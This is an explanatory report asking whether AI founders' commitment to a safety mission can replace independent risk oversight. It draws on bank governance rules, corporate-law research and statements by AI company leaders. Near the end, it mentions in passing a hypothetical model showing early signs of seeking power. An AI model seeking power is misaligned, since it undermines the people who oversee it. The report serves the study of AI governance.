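# Whether Founder Commitment to a Safety Mission Can Substitute for Independent Risk Oversight

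## What risk oversight is and when it counts as independent

Risk oversight means checking whether a company has assessed its risks correctly and whether those risks are acceptable, and having some power to act on the findings. Banks and many other large companies give much of this work to people who do not run the business. The founders of several leading AI companies say they went into AI to make it safe, and they have given their companies a safety mission, meaning a declared purpose, ranked beside or above profit, of preventing harm from the technology. Some of these founders also decide whether their own company's risks are acceptable.

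Suppose a co-founder spends a year helping to build an AI model and then, after it has been tested for dangerous abilities, signs a statement that it is safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has also been its Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024, according to the online profile *Jared Kaplan*, and oversees the safety assessments before each release. A co-founder in this position may be sincere and may know the model better than anyone else. But if the judgement is wrong, it is not obvious who would notice or what they could do about it.

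### The three lines model

Companies that want a second check on such decisions usually use the three lines model. It separates the people who take risks, the people who monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors who report to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) traces a similar approach to a 1999 paper by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and regulators that issues international guidance for banks. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

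The decision to release a model shows how risk oversight works. Suppose that three weeks before the planned launch, tests of whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon gave ambiguous results.

The research team and the managers above it are the first line. They built the model, want to ship it and are responsible for managing its risk, so they run the tests, interpret the results, add safeguards and report what they found. In Schuett's version for AI companies, responsibility runs from the project's research lead up to the executive in charge of research or product, such as the chief scientific officer. Kaplan holds much the same post alongside the oversight role.

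Risk and compliance staff form the second line, normally under a chief risk officer. They give the researchers expert advice and challenge their work. Here they might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the dangerous ability, whether anyone competent has attacked the safeguards, and why the company set the threshold for "acceptable" where it did. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist that the senior managers who make risk decisions be different people from those who advise on them. In their framework, the chief risk officer runs the process and challenges management but does not make the risk decisions. They argue that without such a person, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety.

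Internal audit, the third line, is a permanent team with its own reporting line to the board. The term does not cover every audit that staff do in-house. The auditors check who ran the weapons tests, whether the company followed its own safety policy, and whether the risk officer saw all the results, but they do not decide whether to release the model. According to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the people who develop a model often also run its evaluations, and their incentive to ship quickly may lead them to play down a worrying result, consciously or not. An auditor can sit in on the discussion of the results and question an overly favorable interpretation.

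All of this goes to the board of directors, which oversees management and can replace the chief executive. Most directors work part-time and rely on what the executives tell them, so they need the chief risk officer to report how large the risk is and the head of audit to report how far to trust that account. Suppose the risk officer thinks the model is too dangerous, the chief executive disagrees, and the directors hear only the chief executive's view. For the equivalent case in a bank, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) says that if the risk function has not told the board about a significant disagreement with senior management over the level of risk, the head of audit should.

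Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, only evidence that internal audit on its own does some good. Critics point out that second-line staff may lack the skill to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Others worry that when several people share responsibility, none of them will take it. Researchers have more evidence on one part of the model, the risk officers of banks.

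### Job, pay and standing

An independent overseer is a person or body whose job, pay and standing do not depend on the people whose decisions they check. A company can fill every box on this chart and still not have one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) gives the fullest practical guidance on how to establish this independence.

Reporting lines matter because whoever receives a report first can soften it, delay it or lose it. The Committee wants the chief risk officer to report directly to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them without executive directors present. Pay matters because anyone whose bonus or shareholding grows when the product launches stands to lose money by objecting. So the board should review the risk officer's pay and budget, and the bank should set its auditors' pay independently of the units they audit.

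The possibility of dismissal can also put pressure on a chief risk officer, even if no one threatens it. The Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve any removal of a chief risk officer. It also says the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator. Public disclosure matters because it alerts outsiders to a possible problem that the bank could otherwise keep quiet.

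These protections all depend on the board, so they are limited by how independent the board is. If the founder picks the directors, a risk officer who reports to them is still not very independent of the founder. The Committee's definition of an independent director therefore excludes anyone who has management responsibilities or is under undue influence of any kind, including influence that comes from ownership.

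The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also borrows a distinction from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets standards for the profession. Independence is freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work, while objectivity is an unbiased state of mind. A founder's commitment to safety is a state of mind, so it could be evidence of objectivity, though committed people have biases too. It cannot be evidence of independence, because a sincere founder has the same job, pay and reporting line as an insincere one. Much of the disagreement over founders is about how far their state of mind can make up for a lack of independence.

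### Dual-hatting

Dual-hatting means that one person holds both a risk oversight role and a role in the business being overseen. A co-founder who builds the model and also signs it off is a clear case. Banks have had guidance against the practice since at least July 2015, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issued *Corporate governance principles for banks*. Under the text as restated in January 2026, anyone who already holds a senior post, such as head of operations, finance or audit, "should in principle not also serve as the CRO", the chief risk officer.

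The wording is softer than a flat ban, because "in principle" allows exceptions and national authorities apply the Committee's guidance as they see fit. In a footnote, the Committee accepts dual-hatting where it is unavoidable, as in a small bank short of staff, but the two roles should be compatible and should not weaken checks and balances. Its example is a chief risk officer who also leads on one particular area of risk, which is very different from running research. Some regulators have ruled out dual-hatting altogether. Bahrain's central bank adopted the sentence as a binding rule in July 2018, and Thomson Reuters' *HC-6.6.4* (2018) states that the other executives "must not also serve as the CRO".

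Another of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's footnotes is arguably a bigger problem for founders than the rule itself. In it, the Committee sees benefits in staff moving between business and risk jobs, but says that risk managers should not oversee activities for which they previously held line responsibility or whose business decisions they took part in. By that standard, a co-founder who gave up the research post tomorrow should still not oversee the models built before then.

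A risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans has a conflict of interest if a loan they approved later looks bad and somebody has to say so. Some banks therefore let the risk officer veto loans but not approve them. Similarly, an officer who approved the release of an AI model could have a reason to doubt later reports that the model is dangerous. Giving the officer only a veto would reduce this conflict but not eliminate it, because the officer would still decide whether to block the release.

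The Committee's small-bank exception is based on scarcity and comes with a condition about checks and balances. An AI company might argue that the exception fits it rather well, because it lacks people who understand the models and cannot quickly get them by spending more. This argument has some merit, since Schuett concedes that few candidates have expertise in both AI and internal audit. But the Committee never cites the good character of the person holding both roles as a reason to allow the exception.

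### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who say that a founder's commitment can substitute for independent oversight may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

People who say a founder's commitment can substitute for independent oversight may mean that a company with the right founder needs no separate overseer, and that having one would waste money and cause needless delay. For that to be true, commitment would have to keep the founder's aims fixed under pressure and also enable the founder to catch their own honest mistakes. Sincerity does not obviously equip anyone to catch such mistakes.

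Or they may mean that commitment justifies giving the founder the oversight role. On this view, which is a defence of dual-hatting, somebody must still do the checking, with a title, a procedure and formal powers, but that person can be the founder. To support this view, one would need to show that a committed insider judges the company's risks at least as well as an available outsider would, allowing for both what the insider knows and what the insider wants to be true.

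The most modest version of the claim is that a founder's commitment makes weaker oversight sufficient. The company would still have independent overseers, but there could be fewer of them, or they could review the company once a year instead of at every release, or give advice instead of holding a veto. Bank regulators accept a roughly similar arrangement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows adjustments for banks with lower risk profiles, and says that sound governance may let a regulator rely more on a bank's internal processes. Lighter oversight of banks is therefore based on low risk or working internal checks, both of which a regulator can examine. Whether a founder's commitment should also justify lighter oversight depends on how reliably outsiders can recognise it and how long it lasts.

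The modest claim is easy to confuse with the claim that founder commitment can replace oversight outright. Evidence that mission-driven founders take more care than ordinary executives would support the modest claim but add very little support for replacement, because a careful person can still be wrong and have nobody in a position to say so. A single case of a committed founder misjudging a risk would seriously weaken the replacement claim but leave the modest one largely intact.

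### What any overseer needs

This report uses the same four requirements to assess founders, risk officers, boards, auditors and regulators. No standard-setter lists them in this form, but most of the detailed bank rules support at least one of them.

An overseer needs information and the expertise to understand it. The Basel guidance therefore gives internal auditors unrestricted access to a bank's records, data and minutes. A co-founder who helped build the model has a big advantage here, having been present when the team argued about the results of the weapons tests. A part-time director reading a summary of those tests cannot know which results the team argued about.

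Oversight requires both sound motives and sound judgement, because an overseer deciding on a release may serve the wrong interest, or may want the right thing but misread the evidence. A founder's commitment to a safety mission is mostly evidence of sound motives, and even on that point it is not conclusive. A founder can care about safety and also care about winning, being proved right, or not disappointing several hundred colleagues who have worked all year on the launch.

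The overseer must also have the power to stop a decision. Founders usually have plenty of this power, and many risk officers have too little. But when the founder is the overseer, the founder can stop a release, while the company may have no one who can stop the founder when the founder is mistaken.

The last requirement is credibility to outsiders, because an AI model's risks fall largely on people who have no access to the company's test results and no vote on its board. Campos and colleagues point out that without transparency, the public and regulators cannot judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. Outsiders can find out who appoints the risk officer, who sets the officer's pay and whether the last one was fired, but they cannot check a founder's sincerity, since an insincere founder would publish the same mission statement as a sincere one.

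These requirements conflict, because an overseer who is further from the founder tends to be more credible and free of some pressures on motive, but also tends to have less information. In the article on the three lines model, Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, may not get sensitive material about ongoing research, and usually see the company at only one moment in time. A founder has the best information about the AI model, but outsiders have the least reason to believe what the founder says about it.

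## The case for trusting mission-driven founders with oversight

Some people would leave risk oversight with the founder, even though outsiders have little reason to take the founder's word. They think a committed founder would make better decisions than an independent overseer, because few other people both understand the technology and have the will to act on what they see. Most of the theory behind this view comes from scholars of company law, who were writing about founders and investors rather than dangerous technology.

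### Why founders want control

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, ask why so many founders insist on keeping control when they could sell most of their shares, spread the money over many investments and draw a salary. They think founders mainly want to carry out a plan in their own way, without investors stopping it halfway, whereas the usual explanation is that control lets founders take value from other shareholders. Goshen and Hamdani call the value a founder attaches to the plan "idiosyncratic vision". The plan need not involve an invention, but the founder must sincerely believe it will earn more than the market does.

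Outsiders have trouble judging such a plan. When results are poor, they cannot easily tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy, unlucky or facing a temporary setback. Even people with the same information may disagree about what will happen next. Investors therefore want the power to fire the founder, and the founder wants protection against being fired by mistake.

Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as an example. The investors who controlled Ford's first car company wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, Ford resisted the investors again and they replaced him. He kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and it succeeded enormously. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also did well with the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani accept that the story does not show founders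 are always right.

A defender of mission-driven founders can substitute safety for profit in this theory. A founder who holds back an AI model for another month of tests is in Ford's position, facing impatient investors who cannot see what the delay is for. This stretches the theory, though. Goshen and Hamdani's investors chose to take part, and they share in the gains if the founder turns out to be right. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) also models investors as paying less for shares when they expect the founder to abuse control, so the founder bears that cost in advance. These terms do not carry over to the people a dangerous AI model might harm, because they bought no shares and so received no discount.

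### Conflict costs and competence costs

Goshen and Squire (2017), in *Principal Costs*, provide the most useful terms for this position. Whoever controls a company, whether managers or investors, can cause two kinds of loss. A conflict cost arises when they serve the wrong interest, and a competence cost arises when they mean well but err because they lack information, expertise or talent. Moving control from managers to investors reduces the losses that managers cause but increases those that investors cause. The best division of control minimizes the total loss, and it differs from company to company.

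An independent overseer in the investors' place should reduce conflict costs but will probably add competence costs, because outsiders know less. If the founder is sincerely committed to safety, there is little conflict to remove, and the overseer will mostly add mistakes. This is a serious argument, and people who favour independent oversight tend to pass over it too quickly.

However, Goshen and Squire want lawmakers to presume that a company has chosen its structure well only where there is no clear market failure. Harm to people outside the company is a textbook market failure, because the company does not pay for it unless forced to. Their theory can therefore explain why founder control suits a company and its investors, but it gives no reason to presume that it suits everyone else.

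Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, applies the same distinction to AI companies, treating their managers as society's agents. OpenAI and Anthropic gave some control to outsiders with no financial stake, such as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect a majority of the company's directors. Weiss accepts that these outsiders probably have purer motives than founders who want to make money, but he doubts that this makes them better at deciding what is safe. Where a risk is mainly technical, he thinks profit-seeking founders might decide better despite their motives.

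If that holds for founders who want profit, it should hold more strongly for founders who want safety, because they have the same knowledge and less of a conflict of interest. Weiss does not draw this conclusion. He wants to warn policymakers against relying on unusual company structures, and he does not propose founders as a replacement for outside checks.

### Four arguments for the founder

The first reason to trust founders is their knowledge of the technology. Weiss divides competence into technical skill, or understanding how a system works and might misbehave, and policy skill, or understanding what it could do to society. If a control system for nuclear missiles picks targets by a method nobody can inspect, the consequences of failure are obvious, but it is hard to know whether the system will follow instructions. With software that picks songs, the method may be simple and the effects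 on culture hard to foresee. Founders' inside knowledge is a large advantage in the missile case, which catastrophic AI risk often resembles more closely. However, judging a biological weapons test also takes biologists and security specialists, who may know things the founder does not.

The founder could instead advise an independent overseer, who would make the decision. Weiss answers that overseers who know less than the founder and suspect the founder's motives may block a safe product. He adds in a footnote that they would have no such reason to doubt a founder who advised against a release. An overseer who replaces the founder may approve something the founder would have caught, but one with only a veto cannot release anything the founder wants to hold back, so the only mistakes this overseer adds are needless delays. These delays cost money and keep useful products from people, but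 they seem fairly minor compared with a catastrophe.

The founder's advantage also shrinks as a company grows. Weiss expects it to be greatest before there is a product, when the technology exists mostly in the founders' heads. In a company with thousands of staff, the founder also has to rely on summaries.

Another argument is that founders have the authority to act quickly. A founder with secure control can cancel a launch the same afternoon, whereas a hired chief executive may have to persuade the board and could lose the job. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, notes that founders are less likely than other chief executives to be removed and probably have more influence over decisions.

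But formal control is not enough if the company needs outside funding, as Weiss shows with a small example. Suppose a product is worth 5 units to society now, and 15 with an added safety feature. The only investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product now. A perfectly public-spirited person in charge would give in, because a benefit of 5 is better than no product at all, and society would lose the other 10. So even a sincere founder may be unable to wait for the safety feature.

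Secure control also lets a founder carry on when others would stop. Kim and colleagues studied companies with dual-class shares, which give founders or other insiders more votes per share than the public gets. When sales growth was low and cutting back might have made sense, investment at older dual-class companies responded less to the available opportunities than at comparable companies with ordinary shares. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that founders want to preserve what they have built. These were financial decisions, not safety decisions, but they give some reason to doubt that a founder would shut down a favourite project.

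Founders may also think further ahead than the next quarter. In Fahlenbrach's account, they often see the company as their life's achievement, which gives them a reason to pass up quick gains. A founder who expects to be responsible for the company in twenty years also has good reason to avoid an early disaster. But a long view can also justify haste. A founder who believes that the first company to build very powerful AI will shape the next century might accept a risk that a manager focused on the next quarter would refuse.

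The last argument is that founders don't have the weaknesses of hired overseers. Goshen and Squire quote a passage from the Gospel of John as an early comment on people who manage what belongs to others: a hired hand "is not the shepherd and does not own the sheep", and runs away when the wolf comes. A hired compliance officer may follow the procedure because nobody gets into trouble for following it, may lack the standing to contradict a celebrated scientist, and may be afraid of dismissal.

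All of this can be true of a weak compliance officer, but the person the officer fears is usually the founder or someone the founder appointed. The Basel Committee's rules on pay and dismissal address that fear by protecting the officer, and a company could adopt them without putting the founder in charge of oversight. The comparison with the shepherd is also weak because the shepherd owns the flock. A founder may care a great deal about the public, but most of what an AI disaster would destroy belongs to other people.

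### A company built on the idea

Safe Superintelligence is probably the purest example of this position. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement they promised a single product, a safe AI system far more capable than people, and said their business model kept safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They planned to advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of it. They mentioned no trustees, safety committee or outside auditor, and relied instead on their own commitment to the mission and on having no earlier products to sell.

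The plan is coherent because removing product launches removes one of the main reasons to play down a bad test result. But it still leaves the founders to decide whether safety is ahead, so it depends on who they are. In mid-2025 Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over as chief executive. By then investors had valued the company at about $32 billion, although it had not released a product. Gross's departure is not evidence that anyone's commitment weakened, but it shows how quickly a company can lose part of a safeguard that consists of three people.

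### What giving away 80% proves

Outsiders cannot see a founder's motives, so they look for costly signals, which are acts that demand more sacrifice than an insincere person would accept. Giving away a fortune is a much better signal than publishing a mission statement, because a founder motivated mainly by money would presumably keep it.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) reports a broader pledge of 80% of their wealth. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares. If the pledge covers only those shares, each would give away about 192 million and keep about 48 million.

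The pledge is decent evidence that the founders want something other than personal riches. It would be stronger evidence if they had already transferred the shares, because they give up little until they do. The pledge also does less to reduce the financial conflict than it might seem. Both the shares they keep and the shares they plan to give away gain value if a launch goes well, so even a founder who intends to spend the money on vaccines has a strong reason to want a high share price.

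People can give up money and still want influence or want to win. Goshen and Hamdani list pride, fame and political power among the rewards of control that only the founder enjoys. The pledge does not reduce those rewards, because the founders' voting majority at Anthropic does not depend on how many shares they keep. The pledge also isn't evidence that the founders are competent.

A more telling signal would be for the founders to give up revenue to avoid a risk, for example by cancelling a profitable release. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly says in the ABC News report that she expects the real test to come when public benefit is costly.

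### How founder-led companies perform

Fahlenbrach's study is among the best-known evidence that founders run companies differently. Of the 2,327 large American listed companies in his data from 1992 to 2002, 361 had a founder or co-founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. An investor who had bought equal amounts of every founder-led company's shares would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. The gap was 4.4% a year after he adjusted for industry, company age, the chief executive's shareholding and other differences. Founder-led companies also spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, and they were more likely to make acquisitions within their own industry.

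These results are consistent with founders knowing the business and investing for the long term. But the founders may not have caused them, since founders may simply stay on at companies that are doing well. To address this in his work on investment, Fahlenbrach used two facts that should affect whether a founder is still in charge without directly affecting recent decisions: whether the company bore a founder's name when it listed, and whether it dated from before 1940. *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2009) addressed the same problem using the number of founders and the share who had died. It found that good performance made a founder less likely to remain chief executive, the opposite of what a sceptic would expect.

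Other research is much less favorable to founders. Victor Bennett of Duke University and his co-authors found that founder-led companies were 9.4% less productive on average, as reported in Quartz's *We finally have proof that visionary founders make the worst CEOs*. Those companies also had lower management scores, which typically rose after the founder left. Fitzgerald (2022), in *Til Death Do Us Part*, describes considerable disagreement in the research and quotes Bob Lutz, a former vice chairman of General Motors, who thought founders were dreamers and generally bad at mundane tasks. Lutz was not talking about safety, but much of risk oversight is mundane work, such as keeping records, following up on missing tests and checking that fixes worked.

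Fahlenbrach acknowledges that founders may take more risks than other chief executives, and that the 1990s were a good decade for taking them. This is the main problem with applying his evidence to catastrophic risk. A strategy that earns an extra 4% in most years but ruins the company one year in fifty would usually look very successful over ten years. Shareholders can also survive the ruin of one company by spreading their money across hundreds, but the public has no similar protection if the harm reaches everyone.

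### Managers' commitment and workplace injuries

Research on factories, hospitals and building sites comes closer to the question because it measures harm instead of profit. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many earlier studies of safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much safety matters at work. Of the parts of safety climate it examined, employees' belief that management was committed to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries, and stronger belief was associated with fewer injuries.

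This supports the modest claim that commitment makes a company safer. But Beus and colleagues also found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Some of the link may therefore come from workers concluding after an accident that management does not care. The studies also measure what employees think of their managers, and an AI company's staff might think highly of a founder who is wrong.

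Common injuries are a poor guide to rare disasters. A workplace with many small accidents gets frequent feedback, so committed managers can see what is going wrong and fix it. BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005, killing 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker later found that BP had wrongly taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. Similarly, a founder's record of no serious incidents with an AI model gives very little information about the worst case.

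### How founder control ages

Even people who trust a founder today may wonder how long they should. Companies with dual-class shares offer some evidence, because their founders or other insiders stay in control long after other companies would have let shareholders decide.

Dual-class companies often do well in the first years after listing. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) matched American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2019 and compared their Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. The dual-class companies' Tobin's Q was 14% higher on average at the end of their listing year. The advantage was greater where a founder still held a top job, and it came mainly from companies with younger founders. It had turned into a discount about seven to nine years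 after listing.

Companies that choose dual-class shares may already differ from other companies, as Cremers and colleagues acknowledge. Kim and colleagues partly address this problem by following companies that switched. Of about 1,150 American companies that had dual-class shares at some point between 1971 and 2022, roughly 230 started with one class and adopted them later, and about 350 gave them up. Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 in the year of adoption, compared with companies that kept a single class, but the gain had almost disappeared after ten years. The companies also produced more patents, and that increase lasted. Founders with secure control apparently kept inventing, while investors became less sure that the benefits would reach them.

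The advantage of having a founder as chief executive may fade sooner still. *How Long Should a Founder Remain CEO?* (Hendricks, Howell and Bingham, 2021) analysed more than 2,000 listed companies and found that the advantage fell to zero three years after listing and then turned negative. These are averages, and founders vary a lot. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), which summarises an earlier version of the work by Cremers and colleagues, reports that companies that started with a valuation premium showed no harm from dual-class shares in their first decade, while those that started at a discount stayed there. Investors could apparently tell some of the good cases from the bad at the outset, but there is no comparable market price for how well a founder judges catastrophic risk.

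A share price also leaves out any harm the company never has to pay for, so a fall in value does not mean that founders became more careless about safety. Cremers and colleagues suggest two causes that are still worth taking seriously. They think a founder's special skills matter less once the original vision is largely complete, and that conflicts grow as founders sell shares but keep their votes. In their data, companies where this gap between votes and ownership widened after listing dropped sharply in value.

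If Anthropic's founders honor the 80% pledge by giving away most of their shares but keep their votes, they will widen the gap between their control and their financial stake. The comparison may be unfair, because a founder who gives shares to charity is probably less inclined to enrich himself than one who sells them to fund his own spending. But giving the shares away would still leave the founders with less to lose if they used their control badly.

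Cremers and colleagues think their results tend to support a shareholder vote, seven years after listing, on whether founders should keep their extra votes. They add that only about 20% of companies gave up dual-class shares on their own within a decade. Kim and colleagues are more wary of expiry dates, because founders who expect to lose control may put less effort into the company from the beginning. That worry is reasonable for innovation, but it applies much less to a founder's role in approving the company's own risks, which could end on a fixed date and leave the founder free to run everything else.

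## The case for overseers who do not answer to the founder

People who want independent overseers mainly argue that someone independent should check a company's risks even when the founder is honest and sincerely cares about safety. Such a founder may do little harm through self-interest but can still make harmful mistakes.

On this view, the founder keeps running the company, but either the founder or an independent overseer can hold back a model's release.

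### What AI founders have said about founder control

Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have made this case. In November 2015, shortly before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. No founder could have approved such a release alone, although the three together could have outvoted the outsiders.

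OpenAI (2024) published that email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, along with an angrier exchange from September 2017. By then the founders needed billions of dollars for computing power and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to control the company at first, though he expected his influence to shrink as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, nearly accepted, but then wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.

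Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they feared he would keep it anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary", and objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They thought his intentions in 2017, even if sincere, were a poor guide to what he would do years later with far more power. They also rejected his view that their freedom to leave was protection enough, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

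OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own positions when they made their argument. But the argument does not depend on their motives, and it seems to apply to other founders as well as Musk.

When an interviewer asked Altman in June 2023 whether the world should trust him, he answered that "No one person should be trusted here" and that it was important that the board could fire him, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. The board did fire him that November, but he was back within days. His remark was legally sound. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that a chief executive acts as the board's delegate and that the board must monitor the chief executive's performance, however valuable that person is.

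When Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025). He later told a podcast that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, nobody picked these people for their judgement about catastrophic risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also counts AI companies among the actors that might abuse powerful AI. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate to govern them.

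Altman has also warned about sincere people in particular. In an interview covered by SiliconANGLE, he worried that people so nervous about AI that they "feel a need to protect the world" could, out of fear, cause most people to lose their say over the future.

Altman and Amodei gave up no power by telling people not to trust them, and saying this can be a good way to seem trustworthy. But their remarks do make it awkward for either company to argue that its founder's good intentions are enough.

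### Judging one's own case

In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, then England's most senior judge, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. The Lords did not think the shares had influenced him, but they held that nobody, however honest, should be a judge in their own cause. Bias is usually hard to prove, and the biased person may not notice it, so the rule does not require proof of it.

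A founder deciding on a release has at least as much at stake as the Lord Chancellor did, and giving up the shares would not remove all of that personal stake. Altman said at the same 2023 event that he had enough money but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from his work at OpenAI, including an interesting life and the chance to have an impact.

The conflict is sharpest when a company has promised to pause if its safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in safety policies published in 2023 and 2024. Schuett points out that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They might meet every requirement in the policy without serving its purpose. Internal auditors could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

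Campos and colleagues want companies to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and which test results will require which safeguards. Most of this work would happen before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. A founder who wrote down a limit in January has less room to decide in June that the model falls just inside it. But a founder who can set the limit alone can also change it, so the limit is much stronger if someone else has to agree to any change.

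In the 2017 emails, Sutskever and Brockman were unusually frank about how they had experienced this kind of conflict. They admitted that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions, so they had not pushed back on control. They had also kept quiet for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They realised their mistake only the day before they wrote, while considering their final commitment. This looks like motivated reasoning, a well-studied tendency to weigh evidence, usually without noticing, in favour of the conclusion one wants. They deserve credit for catching it, but a company should not have to rely on its founders to notice their own bias.

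### Telling sincere founders from insincere ones

Even close colleagues can find a founder's motives hard to read. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with Altman for nearly two years, asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. Amodei, once OpenAI's vice president of research, says in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he left because he could not trust its leaders and felt their values were not what they claimed. He now runs a direct competitor, so he is not a neutral source, but he saw much more of OpenAI's leaders than an outsider could.

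Founders also disagree about each other. In 2017 Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman told him they shared the worry. Amodei has known Hassabis for 15 years and names him as someone he trusts. If well-informed people disagree this much about one man, a member of the public with only a mission statement to go on has little chance of judging whether a founder can be trusted.

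The cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows how little outsiders can learn from a founder's declared mission. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was famous for promising to give away nearly all his wealth. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the new chief executive, John Ray, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. People still argue about whether his altruism was genuine, but either way, customers could not learn from his promise who was checking what happened to their money. FTX is weaker evidence about honest founders who misjudge a risk, since its collapse involved fraud.

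Critics have accused Anthropic of "safety theater". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answers that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future. That is fair, but the most important claim, that a new model is safe enough to release, is among those nobody can verify yet. An overseer's formal independence is easier to check, though a director who is the founder's old friend might pass every test of it.

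### When the founder leaves or changes

Trust in a founder does not automatically extend to a successor. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever and another co-founder, John Schulman, had also left the company by September 2024. Anyone who trusted OpenAI in 2016 because of its founders was relying on a rather different group eight years later. A founder may also die, and the voting shares may pass to people who have never thought much about AI safety. Rules that protect an overseer's pay and job apply to whoever holds the post, so they can remain in force after both the founder and the overseer have gone.

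A founder's change of mind is harder to spot than a departure. In the June 2026 interview, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could lose its values as it grew. He attributed the danger to rapid changes in staff and did not expect his or his co-founders' values to change. He said he spends perhaps half his time talking to the company about its culture. He may be right about himself, but few people expect their values to change, so his confidence is weak evidence that his won't. Staff changes would also affect his ability to oversee risk, because he depends on staff for information.

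Overseers also leave and change, and a timid risk officer may succeed a strong one. A board can replace the timid officer, but it may have no way to replace a founder who holds most of the votes.

### How one person's blind spot spreads

A founder often chooses the senior staff and sets the research priorities. If the founder underrates a danger, the company may never run the tests that could reveal it. Schuett wants internal auditors to examine how the company decides which tests to run, and to find out what other companies test for. Auditors could also try to predict later test results from the first few. If their predictions were often wrong, the board would have reason to trust the tests less.

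Campos and colleagues describe how leaders can be misinformed even when no one intends to deceive them. Managers at every level have an incentive to pass on good news, so only a small fraction of the relevant information may reach the top, and leaders then underestimate the risk. An admired founder could make this worse, because people who joined for the founder's vision may be slow to report that the company's proudest achievement has failed a safety test.

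This is partly why Campos and colleagues want the board to check senior managers' decisions about risk. They argue that the board has the specific task of looking further ahead. Founders may also take a long view, but it can be wrong, and a board with its own risk or audit committee is more likely to notice. Auditors should also work outside the teams that handle the risk, so that peer pressure does not stop them from challenging decisions. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management can quickly become purely performative without regular independent checks.

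Independent auditors can also help employees who disagree with their bosses. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could take the matter to the board without making sensitive details public. If the founder were both research lead and risk overseer, the engineer would have to complain to the person who made the threat.

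### A worked example with two reviewers

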